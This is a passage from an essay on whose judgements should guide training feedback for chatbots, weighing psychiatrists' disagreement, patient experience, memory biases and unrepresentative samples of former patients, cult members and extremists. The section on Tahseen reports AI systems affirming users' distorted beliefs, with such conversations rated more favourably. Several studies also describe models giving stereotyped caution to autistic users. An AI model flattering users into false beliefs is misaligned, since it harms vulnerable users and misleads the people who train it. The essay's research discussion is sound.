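The agreement score would be 1 if all three psychiatrists gave each answer the same score, and near 0 if scores depended almost entirely on who was scoring and on chance. Researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Jafari and colleagues found 0.27 overall, with a low of 0.09 for how clearly the chatbot set out its limits and a high of 0.30 for active listening. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where a bad answer could do the most harm. Their scores for these answers lay about 0.6 points from their average on a five-point scale, compared with 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, where they disagreed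 least. This difference is modest.

A developer might respond by hiring more psychiatrists and averaging their scores. The reliability of an average of k raters is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.27 for a single psychiatrist, the reliability of an average score is 0.53 for three psychiatrists and would be 0.79 for ten, which counts as excellent. The researchers argue that averaging would make the scores consistent but not correct. On the chatbot's limits, the strictest psychiatrist gave a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases where the most lenient gave a 4. Averaging those scores gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist believes is right. "You end up steering your model toward no one's ideal at all," Jafari told Stanford HAI. The team also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting, and they split almost evenly on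 safety, empathy and correctness too.

Interviews afterwards suggested why the psychiatrists disagreed. The first asked whether each answer could hurt someone, and generally passed those that couldn't. The second worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and never try again. The third thought an answer that suited one culture might be wrong for another. Because a chatbot can't know who is reading, the third psychiatrist gave an answer high marks for limits only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues regard these as reasonable clinical philosophies that further training would not reconcile.

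Three people are too few to show how much psychiatrists in general disagree, and the scoring method may exaggerate the disagreement. A harsh rater and a lenient one can give different scores but still prefer the same answer out of two, and most preference data consist of such choices. But clinicians also disagree when they compare answers. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, had clinicians choose between pairs of answers to therapy questions, with ties allowed. Their agreement was 0.18 on which answer was safer and 0.05 on which was better overall, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Measures of this kind come out low when most raters favour the same side, as they did here. With ties left out, each clinician matched the majority of the others 80% of the time on safety, but only 66%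 on overall preference.

Clinicians may agree more about a user's suicide risk than about how well a chatbot responds to it. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), AI systems played users whose level of suicide risk the researchers had set in advance. Clinicians who read the conversations chose the intended level in 71.6% of 208 ratings, and some of the misses may have been due to unconvincing simulated users. When clinicians rated chatbots' behaviour for an earlier version of the same test, described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), pairs of them gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but the contrast is plausible because clinicians' training covers recognising suicide risk and does not yet cover how a chatbot should respond to it.

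These results don't imply that patients would agree more. The psychiatrist study included no patients, and Jafari and colleagues expect that including them, along with carers and peer support workers, would add to the disagreement. Still, the results weaken one reason for preferring professionals, that they could give developers a single expert standard. If the second psychiatrist is right that some safe answers drive people away, professionals can't identify those answers by themselves, and someone who was suicidal last year and closed a chat after getting one can help.

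### When both groups judge the same AI answers

In the most useful comparisons, users and professionals judge the same answers. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists rated answers to questions posted on a public forum. Each question had one answer from a therapist and one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, and the researchers did not mention AI until the ratings were finished.

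Both users and therapists preferred the AI answers, which they found clearer, more supportive and more respectful. The therapists also judged them more acceptable professionally. Yet 76% of users would rather take their own problems to a human therapist. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend an AI model even for general information, and 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice given in therapy. Both groups evidently distinguished between a well-written answer and a source they would rely on, which a developer who collected only their ratings would have missed.

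About 70% of the users had been in therapy. Wang and colleagues found that those with less than a year of it were less inclined to favour ChatGPT's answers over the therapists' than people who had never had therapy. People with more therapy leaned the same way, but less clearly, and the difference disappeared for Gemini's answers. So experience had some influence on ratings, but not a consistent one. The therapists' answers also came from a forum, where therapists may have written more hastily than they would for their own clients.

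*It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), a study of workplace advice, found a sharper conflict. Eleven autistic people asked about their own difficulties at work in two chat windows, one connected to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and the other to a disguised human. Nine of the 11 preferred the chatbot, and on average they rated it higher for usefulness, understanding and dependability. The researchers then showed the exchanges to a counsellor who runs a job-training programme for autistic students.

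She thought some of the advice was just what she would have given, such as keeping a written record of a conflict with a supervisor. But she found much of it misleading. The chatbot told people to be "approachable" without explaining how, and she pointed out that the usual ways, such as eye contact, are hard for many autistic people. It encouraged them to embrace their unique qualities, although people she knew of had got into trouble by doing so. It also prepared workers only for conversations that went well, so they would have no idea what to do next if a supervisor refused a request for adjustments.

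It is partly true that the professional saw dangers the autistic participants didn't, because she knew what had happened to other people who acted on similar advice. The participants gave their ratings straight after the chat, before they could have tried any of the advice at work, so although they knew what it was like to be autistic, they had no experience of following it. Many of the qualities they praised, such as clear formatting, speed and privacy, had little to do with the content of the advice.

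But the participants also knew things the counsellor's review did not cover. Several had nobody at work they could safely ask, and had been hurt when they relied on friends and family. A chatbot that patiently explained things without judging them was better than what they had. Jang and colleagues concluded that a chatbot built to follow the counsellor's practice would not be the kind of assistant the participants wanted. Her profession usually aims to help people fit a workplace's expectations, while the participants wanted help understanding a world that other people had arranged. Neither her caseload nor their experience settles which aim the chatbot should serve, because that is a question about values.

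Being autistic is not itself a value change, and one counsellor can't represent her profession, so the study shows how the two kinds of knowledge can lead to different judgements, but not how often they do. People with the same experience can also disagree with each other. For *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) generated 345,000 answers from six AI models to questions about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day. When the user mentioned being autistic, the models more often advised avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance. The researchers discussed the results with 11 autistic people. Some felt that the cautious advice affirmed them, while others found it infantilising and worried that it would leave vulnerable people isolated.

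The two studies suggest how a developer could go wrong by listening to only one critic. The counsellor objected that the chatbot assumed its users were not autistic. A developer might respond by making the chatbot adjust to users who say they are autistic, and end up with the stereotyped caution that Wohn and colleagues found. The models in both studies are old, but newer ones could make the same mistake in subtler ways.

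In the therapy chatbot study mentioned earlier, Beikzadeh and colleagues surveyed 335 people with experience of mental health problems about what matters in therapy, and used their preferences to train a model. Empathy was the top priority for 62.7% of them, though they rated all the qualities similarly for importance. A model trained for empathy alone won 93.6% of its comparisons with other models on empathy, but only 47.8% on safety. A model trained for both won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety.

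These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem that patients' priorities make a chatbot less safe unless professionals add a correction. AI models playing 50 of the patients judged them, including the ones on safety, and the patients themselves had never approved a dangerous answer. Clinicians compared a later model, trained on safety and five qualities that included empathy and patient autonomy, with the untrained one and preferred the trained model on every measure. In this case, at least, patients' stated priorities led to answers that clinicians also thought were better.

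### Peer workers and recovering counsellors

All these studies measure opinions about answers, but research in mental health services can measure what happens to patients. Many services employ staff who have used mental health care themselves and now support current patients. A Cochrane review by Pitt, Lowe and colleagues (2013), *Consumer-providers of care for adult clients of statutory mental health services*, found 11 randomised trials with 2,796 participants. Five compared these peer workers with professionals in similar roles, mostly as case managers.

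Patients did about equally well with peer workers and with professionals. Their quality of life, symptoms, satisfaction and hospital admissions did not differ significantly, although patients with peer workers used crisis services slightly less. The peer workers spent more of their time face to face with patients and less in the office. Since the five trials had only 581 participants in total, they could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction.

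Addiction treatment offers a similar comparison, because many counsellors are in recovery themselves. Culbreth (2000) reviewed the research in *Substance Abuse Counselors with and without a Personal History of Chemical Dependency* and found that clients' outcomes did not differ between the two kinds of counsellor, although those in recovery tended to hold different views of addiction from their colleagues and to use different methods.

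These findings count equally against the claim that only people who have been through a change can help others through it and the claim that a peer worker is an inferior substitute for a professional. But they are limited as evidence about raters. A counsellor works with one client for months and can see when something isn't working, whereas a rater reads an answer once. Recovering counsellors have usually had professional training as well, so their results don't show what experience alone contributes. Two groups can also get equal results for different reasons. For example, one may spot warning signs while the other hears more from clients.

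Premise 2 is therefore too simple. Professionals don't need personal experience to rate life with a stoma, recognise danger or manage a case. They do depend on experienced people for details of daily life that patients don't think to report, and for knowing how an answer comes across to someone in trouble. A developer who has hired 260 experts still has a reason to ask patients, but not to dismiss the experts.

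### When people's accounts of themselves are unreliable

Some professionals would make a stronger case for their own role. Tahseen (2026) argues in *When AI Colludes* that psychiatrists can recognise when a person's account of herself is unreliable, a skill that AI development lacks. A patient who fears detention in hospital may play down his psychosis, and one who wants a controlled drug may exaggerate her distress. Others are sincere but mistaken, such as people who have spent so long in institutions that they describe their needs in the institution's terms. Clinicians compare the patient's account with their own observations, what relatives say and the usual course of the illness. Psychiatrists call it "collusion" when a clinician accepts an unreliable account without checking.

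Tahseen, a psychiatrist in the English health service, thinks AI systems can do something structurally similar when nobody has assessed how reliable the person giving the input is, training rewards agreement with that person, and nothing corroborates what the person says. She thinks preference data and live conversations often meet all three conditions. As evidence, she cites an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Among conversations with user feedback, those with more potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher approval rate than the rest. She notes that such feedback is unrepresentative, and the analysis did not confirm that anyone had come to believe anything false.

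She proposes that clinicians help write instructions for raters, specifying when they should prefer an answer that challenges a distorted account over one that affirms it. The developer would publish the instructions and figures on how consistently raters applied them. She also wants clinicians to help with adversarial testing and with checking live conversations. She accepts that nobody has yet shown that these measures would make models safer. Her safeguards include external audits and representation for people with lived experience, because clinicians' influence needs oversight too.

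Her argument is most convincing for people who are unwell when they give their feedback. Someone who believes his neighbours are spying on him shouldn't decide whether a chatbot ought to agree. The argument has much less force against a woman who held that belief five years ago and has since recovered. She can see that it was false, and she may remember which replies made her more suspicious and which made her hesitate. Her memory could be wrong, but that is a different problem from delusion. Having a stoma doesn't impair a person's grasp of reality.

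The argument can also be misused. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Carel and Kidd (2014) argue in *Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare* that ill people are especially vulnerable to this because others tend to assume that illness has made them confused or overemotional. Health professionals may then ignore what a patient says or treat it as a symptom. If a developer asked clinicians which raters were reliable, the clinicians could make the same assumptions. If a former patient objected to an answer that recommended hospital, they might take her objection as a sign of illness, and her feedback might be discarded.

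This reply allows people to doubt a patient, but only for a reason that concerns the particular person or claim, not because of a diagnosis in her file. Tahseen largely agrees, since she describes the clinician's task as testing an account rather than disbelieving it.

Professionals' judgements also need testing. When a psychiatrist rates a chatbot's answer 4 for safety, nobody finds out whether the person who received it came to harm. One psychiatrist told Jafari and colleagues that there is "no blood test for a good response". By Tahseen's own conditions, training a model on uncorroborated clinical scores could count as collusion with the clinicians.

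One practical answer is to have each group judge what it can best check. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* comes close to this. People who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm, partner violence, or substance misuse described what had happened to them. The researchers first tested how well AI models identified and classified the risks in these accounts. They then showed the participants the models' replies and asked how accurately each reply captured their experience and whether its tone and suggestions suited them. The participants could correct a clinician on those questions, even if a clinician might better judge how much danger they had been in.

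## How accurately people judge a change they have lived through

People who live with an illness or disability usually rate their lives more highly than healthy people would expect. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) reports that in 1978, patients on dialysis for kidney failure rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. Developers should believe what the patients report if the patients are right, but premise 3 is doubtful if illness has changed how they remember their lives or how they use the scale.

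### Four explanations for the gap

Healthy people may be bad at forecasting because they think about the machine and forget how much of life would stay the same, or because they picture the first week and forget that people adjust. The psychologist Kahneman (2008) argued that asking members of the public to put a value on being blind measures their fear.

Patients may also have adapted, for instance by learning to use a wheelchair and finding new hobbies, so that they really feel better than they did at first. Their goals may have changed too. A woman who used to judge her life by her career may now judge it by the time she spends with friends. Researchers often count new goals as part of adaptation, but only new goals amount to a value change. The remaining possibility is scale recalibration. After months in hospital, a man may call an ordinary day 8 out of 10 when he would once have called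 it 5, although it feels no better.

Bad forecasts and real adaptation are both reasons to believe patients. Recalibration is a reason to ignore the difference in scores, because it would produce that difference even if nobody's life had improved. If goals have changed, patients and healthy people may both be answering accurately but by different standards, and a developer has to decide which standard to use.

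Riis and colleagues tested whether patients really feel better by measuring mood as it happened. They matched 49 dialysis patients with 49 healthy people of similar age and education and gave everyone a handheld computer for a week. Several times a day, at random, it beeped and they rated their mood at that moment from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Patients averaged 0.70 and healthy people 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the healthy people imagined being on dialysis, they predicted an average of −0.38, an unpleasant mood on balance, although the patients' actual average was pleasant.

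The patients remembered their moods accurately. At the end of the week, their estimates of their average mood came to 0.70, exactly what the computers had recorded. They were much worse at judging how they would have felt if they had never been ill. They guessed an average of 1.16, well above the 0.83 that healthy people reported. So a rater on dialysis might know very well whether an answer describes dialysis correctly, and still exaggerate how much happier she would be without it.

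Patients might use "very pleasant" to mean something milder than healthy people do, and Riis and colleagues could not rule out this recalibration. In *Are They Really That Happy?* (2008), patients also ranked their condition higher among a broad set of conditions than other people did. Recalibration can't explain that difference, because a ranking has no scale points whose meaning can shift.

Changed goals are harder to detect. *Do they just know more or do they also have different preferences* (2022) looked for them in British data on how people value health states. If people with serious anxiety or depression differ from others only in knowing more about these conditions, they should value anxiety and depression differently. They did not, but they gave lower values to states that involved pain, which the study interprets as a sign of different preferences. The data can't show that illness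 caused the difference, and people with depression may know something about how pain feels when combined with depression. Still, the result makes it less likely that better information explains every disagreement between patients and the public.

### Current and former stoma patients

Patients whose colostomies have been reversed value life with a colostomy much less highly than current patients do, even though they might seem ideal judges. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 people who had received a colostomy, including 100 who had since had it reversed and regained normal bowel function. They also surveyed 567 members of the public over the internet, and used the time trade-off method to measure how all three groups valued life with a colostomy.

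Current patients rated life with a stoma bag at 0.84 on average, former patients at 0.64 and the public at 0.63, according to the *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*. Former patients had worn the bag themselves, yet their average was almost the same as the public's. If a woman with Crohn's disease values her present life at 0.7, surgery looks worthwhile by current patients' ratings but not by former patients'.

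Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients may have relied on a theory of how a colostomy affects people rather than on memory. The theory might be that life must have been bad with one and must be better without it. Two studies described in Read and Loewenstein's *Enduring Pain for Money* (1999) make this plausible. In one, women kept daily records of their distress before and during menstruation. The records showed little or no increase during menstruation, but the women later remembered one, as their beliefs about menstruation would have led them to expect. In the other, women who had never given birth reported the same intensity of labour pain as mothers did, so the mothers could have answered without consulting their memories.

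Another explanation is that former patients remember the colostomy well enough but now compare it with something else. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006), in *It must be awful for them*, propose that people judge a state of health against their own current health, and that the first step down from there seems the largest. On this view, people who have a colostomy treat it as normal, while those who have regained normal bowel function see it as a loss, however well they remember having one.

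Lacey and colleagues tested the idea on 159 people with lung disease and 196 healthy people awaiting jury service. Some of them rated a single case, either a person who gets breathless only after heavy exertion or one who is breathless sitting in a chair. Healthy people rated the two cases 16 points apart on a 100-point scale (54.9 and 39.1), because both were far worse than their own health. Patients, most of whom fell between the two cases themselves, rated them 29 points apart (70.3 and 41.6). When people saw five cases of increasing severity together, the gap grew to 45 points for healthy people and 67 for patients. Seeing the whole range widened the gap more than having the disease did, so a developer who asks for scores should show all raters the range first.

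Dolan found a pattern similar to the one among colostomy patients in *The effect of experience of illness on health state valuations*. People in poorer health at the time generally gave higher values to states of illness, but past illness made almost no difference. Both readings predict this. To separate them, researchers could record how often patients' bags leak, how they sleep and what they do each day, and then, after a reversal, ask the same patients about those months. If former patients remember the events correctly but value that life less, the change in their present state is the better explanation. If they also remember more leaks than they had, they are probably relying on a theory.

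### Adapting to a stoma that may be temporary

Another possible reason for the former patients' low values is that their time with a stoma really was worse. They all had stomas that could be reversed, and many would have known this from the start.

*Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) followed 71 people with new stomas, of whom 41 said their stomas were reversible and 30 said theirs were permanent. Whether a stoma can be reversed depends mostly on anatomy, so the two groups were unlikely to differ much in temperament. Participants answered questions about their lives one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital.

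| | One week | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1–7), permanent stoma | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction (1–7), reversible stoma | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Quality of life (0–10), permanent stoma | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Quality of life (0–10), reversible stoma | 5.80 | 5.29 |

People who expected their stomas to be reversed had the better prognosis but ended up less satisfied than people with permanent stomas, although both groups reported similar trouble with symptoms. The improvement in satisfaction among people with permanent stomas was statistically significant, while the decline in the other group was not. Smith and colleagues suggest that people who expect a reversal may put off adjusting, or keep comparing their present life with the one they hope to get back.

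The study was small, and its sample shrank over time. Only 33 people supplied figures at both one week and six months, though the pattern was the same among them. Cancer was more common in the permanent group and bowel disease in the reversible one, and the researchers adjusted for this. They also excluded scores from after people's reversals, so by six months the reversible group consisted of people who were still waiting. Some of them may have been waiting because they were too ill for another operation.

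If the finding is right, a former patient who says that life with a stoma was miserable may be remembering accurately. Her memory would still be a poor guide for someone considering a permanent stoma, because she never had to adapt to one. The woman with Crohn's disease should hear from people who knew, as she would, that their stomas were permanent.

### Predictions and memories in the first months

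Some studies ask the same people to predict how they will feel, then report how they do feel, and finally recall how they felt before. *After Adversity Strikes* (Peeters, Smith and colleagues, 2011) did this with people who had just lost a limb. Two weeks after leaving hospital, the patients had an average wellbeing score of 56.2. They expected it to reach 63.4 within three months, but it was 56.1. These patients overestimated how much better they would soon feel, whereas healthy people underestimate how well they would adapt to a disability.

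New stoma patients overestimated their improvement both in advance and in hindsight. Over the first month their wellbeing rose by about 4 points. They had expected a rise of about 10, and afterwards they remembered one of about 9. They also remembered an improvement in their general health, which by their own earlier reports had not changed. Peeters and colleagues apparently studied the same group of patients as *Happily Hopeless*, but with somewhat different questions about wellbeing. In these comparisons, they found no significant difference between patients with permanent and temporary stomas, so the idea that hope prevents adaptation needs a larger test.

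Some of these errors may come from the rating scale rather than from people's predictions. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout (2013) interviewed 44 Dutch patients with spinal cord injuries early in rehabilitation, before they left the centre, and once they were living at home. Each time, the patients valued their health by marking a point on a line between death and perfect health, and by the time trade-off, which is harder to recalibrate because it is measured in years, and the length of a year is fixed.

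| Average value | Mark on a line | Time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, early in rehabilitation | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Actual, before leaving the centre | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Actual, at home | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Early prediction of life at home | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Later memory of health before leaving | 0.59 | 0.61 |

On the line, patients predicted too much improvement and later remembered being worse off than they had reported. On the time trade-off, both their predictions and their memories were close to the values they gave at the time. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout tentatively conclude that the patients predicted their adaptation correctly but had come to use the line differently. They also note that there is no objective measure for checking either method.

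The averages were accurate, but many individual answers were not. Whichever method the researchers used, only 37% to 45% of patients predicted or recalled a value to within 0.1 of the one they gave at the time. Errors on the time trade-off were larger, but some were too high and others too low, so they largely cancelled out. A developer could therefore learn something reliable from forty people with spinal injuries but be badly misled by two or three of them on an advisory board.

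People can also misremember how they rated themselves before a change. In *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, McPhail and Haines (2010) studied 101 older hospital patients, who rated their health out of 100 soon after admission and again before they went home. At the second interview, the patients also re-rated their health at admission and tried to recall their original rating. The original ratings averaged 63.2. Looking back, the patients rated their health at admission 45.7 on average, and recalled having rated it 47.5.

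The question about the score they had given makes it possible to split the discrepancy into two parts:

original score − present view = (original score − remembered score) + (remembered score − present view)

63.2 − 45.7 = (63.2 − 47.5) + (47.5 − 45.7)

17.5 = 15.7 + 1.8

Almost the whole discrepancy came from patients misremembering their original scores. If their standards had changed but their memories were sound, they would have said something like "I told you 63, but I now think it was 46." This result may exaggerate the role of memory, because patients tried to recall the original score just after re-rating their earlier health, and some may have repeated the new rating. But they made a similar error on a questionnaire about specific problems such as pain and walking, where answers depend less on how a person interprets the scale.

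The direction of such errors depends on the event people lived through. *A Narrative Literature Review of Bias in Collecting Patient Reported Outcomes Measures* describes two studies of spine surgery in which patients a year later remembered worse symptoms than they had reported before the operation. People who have been injured tend to err the other way and remember their earlier health as a little better than it was. The evidence for this is indirect, because *Retrospective evaluation versus population norms for the measurement of baseline health status* compares remembered health with health after a full recovery. It had 1,937 recovered participants and found only a small bias. In both cases memory exaggerates the effect of the event, making surgery seem more helpful and injury more harmful than it was. A woman who had a stoma because of Crohn's disease might likewise remember the disease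 as worse than it was, which would make answer B look better than it should.

### Pain, where experience lowers the value

Experiencing a condition doesn't always make people rate it more positively. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, suspected that outsiders would underestimate conditions they can't see. They asked 2,656 internet users to value life with either mild or severe chronic pain, using the time trade-off method. Respondents in severe pain valued life with mild chronic pain lower than those with little or no pain did. Respondents in moderate or severe pain valued life with severe chronic pain lower than those with no pain did.

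This is evidence against the idea that patients always talk up their condition to console themselves, and it means a developer can't correct for experience by lowering patients' scores by a fixed amount. Outsiders seem to exaggerate the harm of a visible change, such as a stoma or a wheelchair, and to miss the harm of an invisible one, such as pain. They may also miss the harm of depression and grief, though these results don't cover either.

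An experiment by Read and Loewenstein shows that the apparent effect of experience depends heavily on how people are questioned. One group held a hand in ice water for 30 seconds, which hurts more than most people expect. Another only saw the bucket and heard the procedure described. Everyone then considered 15 offers of $1 to $5 for keeping a hand in the water for one to nine minutes, knowing they might have to go through with one of them. The group that had felt the water accepted an average of 4.2 offers, and the other group accepted 9.9. Yet the two groups gave almost identical ratings of how intense and distressing the pain was or would be, so the effect of experience would not have shown up in ratings alone.

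They also varied how long people waited before deciding. Some participants thought they were taking a test of dexterity, which distracted them from the cold. Of these, the people who decided straight afterwards accepted 2.6 offers, while those who decided a week later accepted 5.6. Among people told to pay attention to the cold, the delay made no significant difference. So some of what people learn from an unpleasant experience can fade within a week, depending on what they were attending to at the time. But even after a week, the distracted group was far more reluctant than people who had never touched the water. Past experience clearly affected people's choices here, unlike in the colostomy survey.

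Read and Loewenstein mention a similar finding about childbirth. Many pregnant women who had given birth before said they didn't want an anaesthetic this time, then changed their minds. They had direct experience both times, and it led them to different answers.

### Asking during a change and asking afterwards

Three raters can therefore all have experienced a stoma and still disagree about it. One left hospital with a stoma last week, another has had hers for five years, and a third had a reversal long ago. *Experience-Based Values*, from the British health economics research organisation OHE, reports that studies usually ignore experience or count only the respondent's present health. It separates past, present and expected future experience, and includes the experience of people who have seen someone else go through a condition. It also notes that differences between studies may reflect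 how long ago the experience was.

People in the middle of a change can report things that will later fade or come to seem normal, such as how frightening the first leak was. Their forecasts are less reliable because they tend to expect too much improvement too soon. People who have settled into a change are the best source on ordinary life with it, but they may have forgotten how hard the beginning was, so an answer they approve of could leave a new patient unprepared. People who have left know what it is like to go back, but their overall judgment of the life they left may reflect their present situation more than that life.

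An advantage of asking people after a change is that they rate their past and present on the same day, by the same standard. Ratings made before and after the change may rest on different standards, as *Is retrospective assessment of health-related quality of life valid?* explains. But people asked afterwards have to rate their past from memory. Neither method is accurate enough to replace the other, and the best evidence comes from asking the same people both before and after the change.

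Almost everyone who compares two lives is no longer living one of them. If the colostomy findings apply to the woman who left a strict church, her account of life outside it is more reliable than her verdict on life inside it. Similarly, someone with a permanent stoma is less reliable about life without one, and the dialysis patients were wrong about how happy good health would have made them. Premise 3 is best supported when experienced people describe their current lives and the developer asks enough of them for individual errors to cancel out. It is much weaker when they judge whether the change made them better off, which is what a rater does when she chooses between an answer that recommends surgery and one that advises against it.

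Notes made at the time can help people judge a change more accurately. McPhail and Haines invent a patient called Bill, who rates his health at 5 out of 10 six months after prostate surgery and thinks it was a 9 before. His doctor checks the file and finds that Bill rated it 3 before the surgery, when he was in pain, having trouble urinating and very anxious. Bill had forgotten the anxiety. He still thinks his other symptoms are worse now, but he is no longer sure that he is worse off overall. A developer could similarly interview raters early in a change and show them their own words before they judge it.

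## Who is missing when only the experienced are asked

Even a perfectly detailed account of life with a stoma describes only one person's life. Premise 4 holds that the experienced people a developer can ask represent everyone who goes through the change. It fails if the people who answer differ systematically from those who don't, and such differences can arise at six or more points.

People who have lived through the same change may have entered it differently. A woman who chose a stoma after months of thought had reasons to expect it would suit her, while a man who woke up with one after emergency surgery had no say. People who chose surgery will probably sound more content than people with stomas in general. They may still be the right people for the woman with Crohn's disease to hear from, because she has a choice too, but they would be the wrong people to ask on behalf of a patient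 whose surgeon has just told him there is no alternative.

Some people die from the value change or from whatever led to it. If they were the ones faring worst, the survivors' average looks too good (survivorship bias). Others live but can't speak for themselves because they have dementia or have relapsed. Someone who is still deluded can speak, but won't volunteer as a person with a delusion. Of those who could take part, a minority join a support group or a panel of raters, and only some of those reply to researchers. Organisers then choose among the volunteers, and tend to prefer people who are articulate and reliable.

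### What 380 answers can show

Suppose 1,000 people go through a change, and afterwards 600 endorse it and 400 regret it. If half of those who endorse it and a fifth of those who regret it reply to a survey, most of the replies will be favourable. If the response rates are reversed, most will be unfavourable.

| | Endorsers reply more | Regretters reply more |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from the 600 endorsers | 300 | 120 |
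| Replies from the 400 regretters | 80 | 200 |
| Favourable share of replies | 79% | 38% |
| True share | 60% | 60% |
| Lowest and highest share the replies allow | 30% to 92% | 12% to 80% |

The size of the error depends on the ratio between the two response rates:

odds in the replies = true odds × (endorsers' response rate / regretters' response rate)

In the first column, the true odds are 600 to 400, or 1.5. Among the replies they become 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75, or 300 to 80. Surveying more people in the same way doesn't help. With 10,000 people there would be 3,800 replies, and 79% of them would still be favourable.

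The bottom row shows what a researcher can conclude without assuming anything about the people who did not reply. In the first column, there are 620 of them. If they all regret the change, only the 300 known endorsers endorse it, or 30%. If they all endorse it, there are 920 endorsers, or 92%. The gap between the two limits always equals the share of people who did not reply, here 62%.

People who regret a change may reply less often than others because they are ashamed or too ill, or more often because they are angry and glad that somebody has finally asked.

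### Former members of controversial religions

Since the late 1970s, scholars of religion have argued about whether to believe people who have left controversial groups. *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members* (Kent and Swanson, 2017) traces the dispute partly to "deprogramming", in which parents hired people to extract their adult children from a group, often by force, and talk them out of it. In 1975, deprogrammers in Toronto worked for three nights on Linda Epstein, a 19-year-old member of the Hare Krishna movement. She then signed a prepared statement saying she would have killed her parents if the movement's leaders had ordered it. By the end of the year she had rejoined and said she had signed under duress.

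Some sociologists began to call the stories of former members "atrocity tales", and studied how campaigners used them rather than whether they were true. Wilson went further in his 1994 booklet *Apostates and New Religious Movements*, arguing that neither researchers nor courts could readily treat a hostile former member as a reliable source, because such a person needs to excuse having joined and can regain self-respect by posing as a victim turned crusader. Kent and Swanson note that the booklet was published by Scientology, which its own former members often attacked.

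A survey in France tried to reach former members of New Acropolis, including those who don't speak publicly about it. New Acropolis, an esoteric association that its critics call a cult, gave researchers its fee records, which listed 530 people who had left between 1986 and 1997. Introvigne (1999), in *Defectors, Ordinary Leavetakers and Apostates*, reports that the team wrote to all of them. The post office returned 236 letters, and 120 people replied. About 12% of those who answered the question called New Acropolis a dangerous cult or said it spread false ideas, while 18% regretted leaving. About two-thirds thought it was interesting but not for them. Introvigne argues that these answers differ from the group's public reputation because hostile former members are visible and most others never discuss the subject.

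That is probably true, but the survey doesn't show how small the hostile minority is. Fourteen people gave hostile answers and 410 didn't reply, so the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 80%. The upper limit is far-fetched, but about 30% is plausible, since the people who didn't reply would only have to be three times as likely to be hostile as those who did. Introvigne notes that hostile former members may have distrusted his research centre, which French opponents of cults accuse of defending them, but are also keener than others to be heard. He suggests that the two tendencies may balance, though the replies can't show whether they do.

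A developer who recruited raters through campaign groups would bias the sample further. Lewis, in *Member versus Ex-member Profiles*, found that former members with hostile attitudes were much more likely to have had contact with anti-cult groups. The groups may have taught them to be hostile, or people hurt by a religion may have sought the groups out. Either way, raters recruited there would be unusually hostile.

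An unrepresentative witness can still tell the truth. Kent and Swanson describe a 1995 English custody case about a child whose mother belonged to the Children of God. Expert evidence persuaded the judge that most former members looked back "more in sorrow than in anger", and he was wary of the hostile minority who testified. One of them, the founder's granddaughter, described an exorcism so extreme that he began to doubt her. He later read what appeared to be the group's own transcript, which showed that her account had been moderate. He found another witness on the same side melodramatic, and thought that a witness for the group had too rosy a view of life.

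Kent and Swanson examined only two court cases, and Kent had long defended the use of such testimony. Their article therefore can't establish how often former members are right, but it is enough to refute Wilson's blanket rule. A developer can learn from a witness like the granddaughter that something happens inside a group, but needs other evidence to find out how often it happens or how most former members feel about leaving.

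### Former extremists in the classroom

People who have left violent movements sometimes work to stop others from joining. An article from EXIT-Germany, which helps people leave the far right, says their part in prevention is "not to be underestimated" and describes them as potential bridge-builders in divided communities.

The organisation also helps decide who does this work. Under the standards EXIT-Germany (2023) published, whether a former extremist goes into political education depends on how the exit went and how the person has developed since. As part of leaving, people reflect on their past in a structured way, discuss it and write about it in a workshop, and the organisation publishes some of the results. This is sensible, since no school wants an unstable speaker, but it means that pupils meet people who left with help, reached conclusions their helpers approve of and can explain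 them in public. They are unlikely to meet anyone who drifted away alone, or who left and went back.

Even a carefully selected speaker may have no effect. *A former right-wing extremist in school-based prevention work* describes a randomised trial with 564 pupils from 50 classes. Some classes attended a seminar with a former right-wing extremist, and about six months later the researchers compared their pupils' far-right attitudes and delinquent behaviour with those of pupils in the other classes. Walsh and Gansewig (2021), in *Involvement of Former Extremists in German Prevention and Education*, conclude that no positive effects were clearly documented.

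The trial tested whether one speaker could influence teenagers, not whether he understood extremism. He might know how recruiters work and still be unable to change the attitudes of a class. Similarly, a rater may understand a value change very well and still give feedback that doesn't improve a chatbot, so a developer would have to test the feedback's effect separately.

### People who had delusional spirals with chatbots

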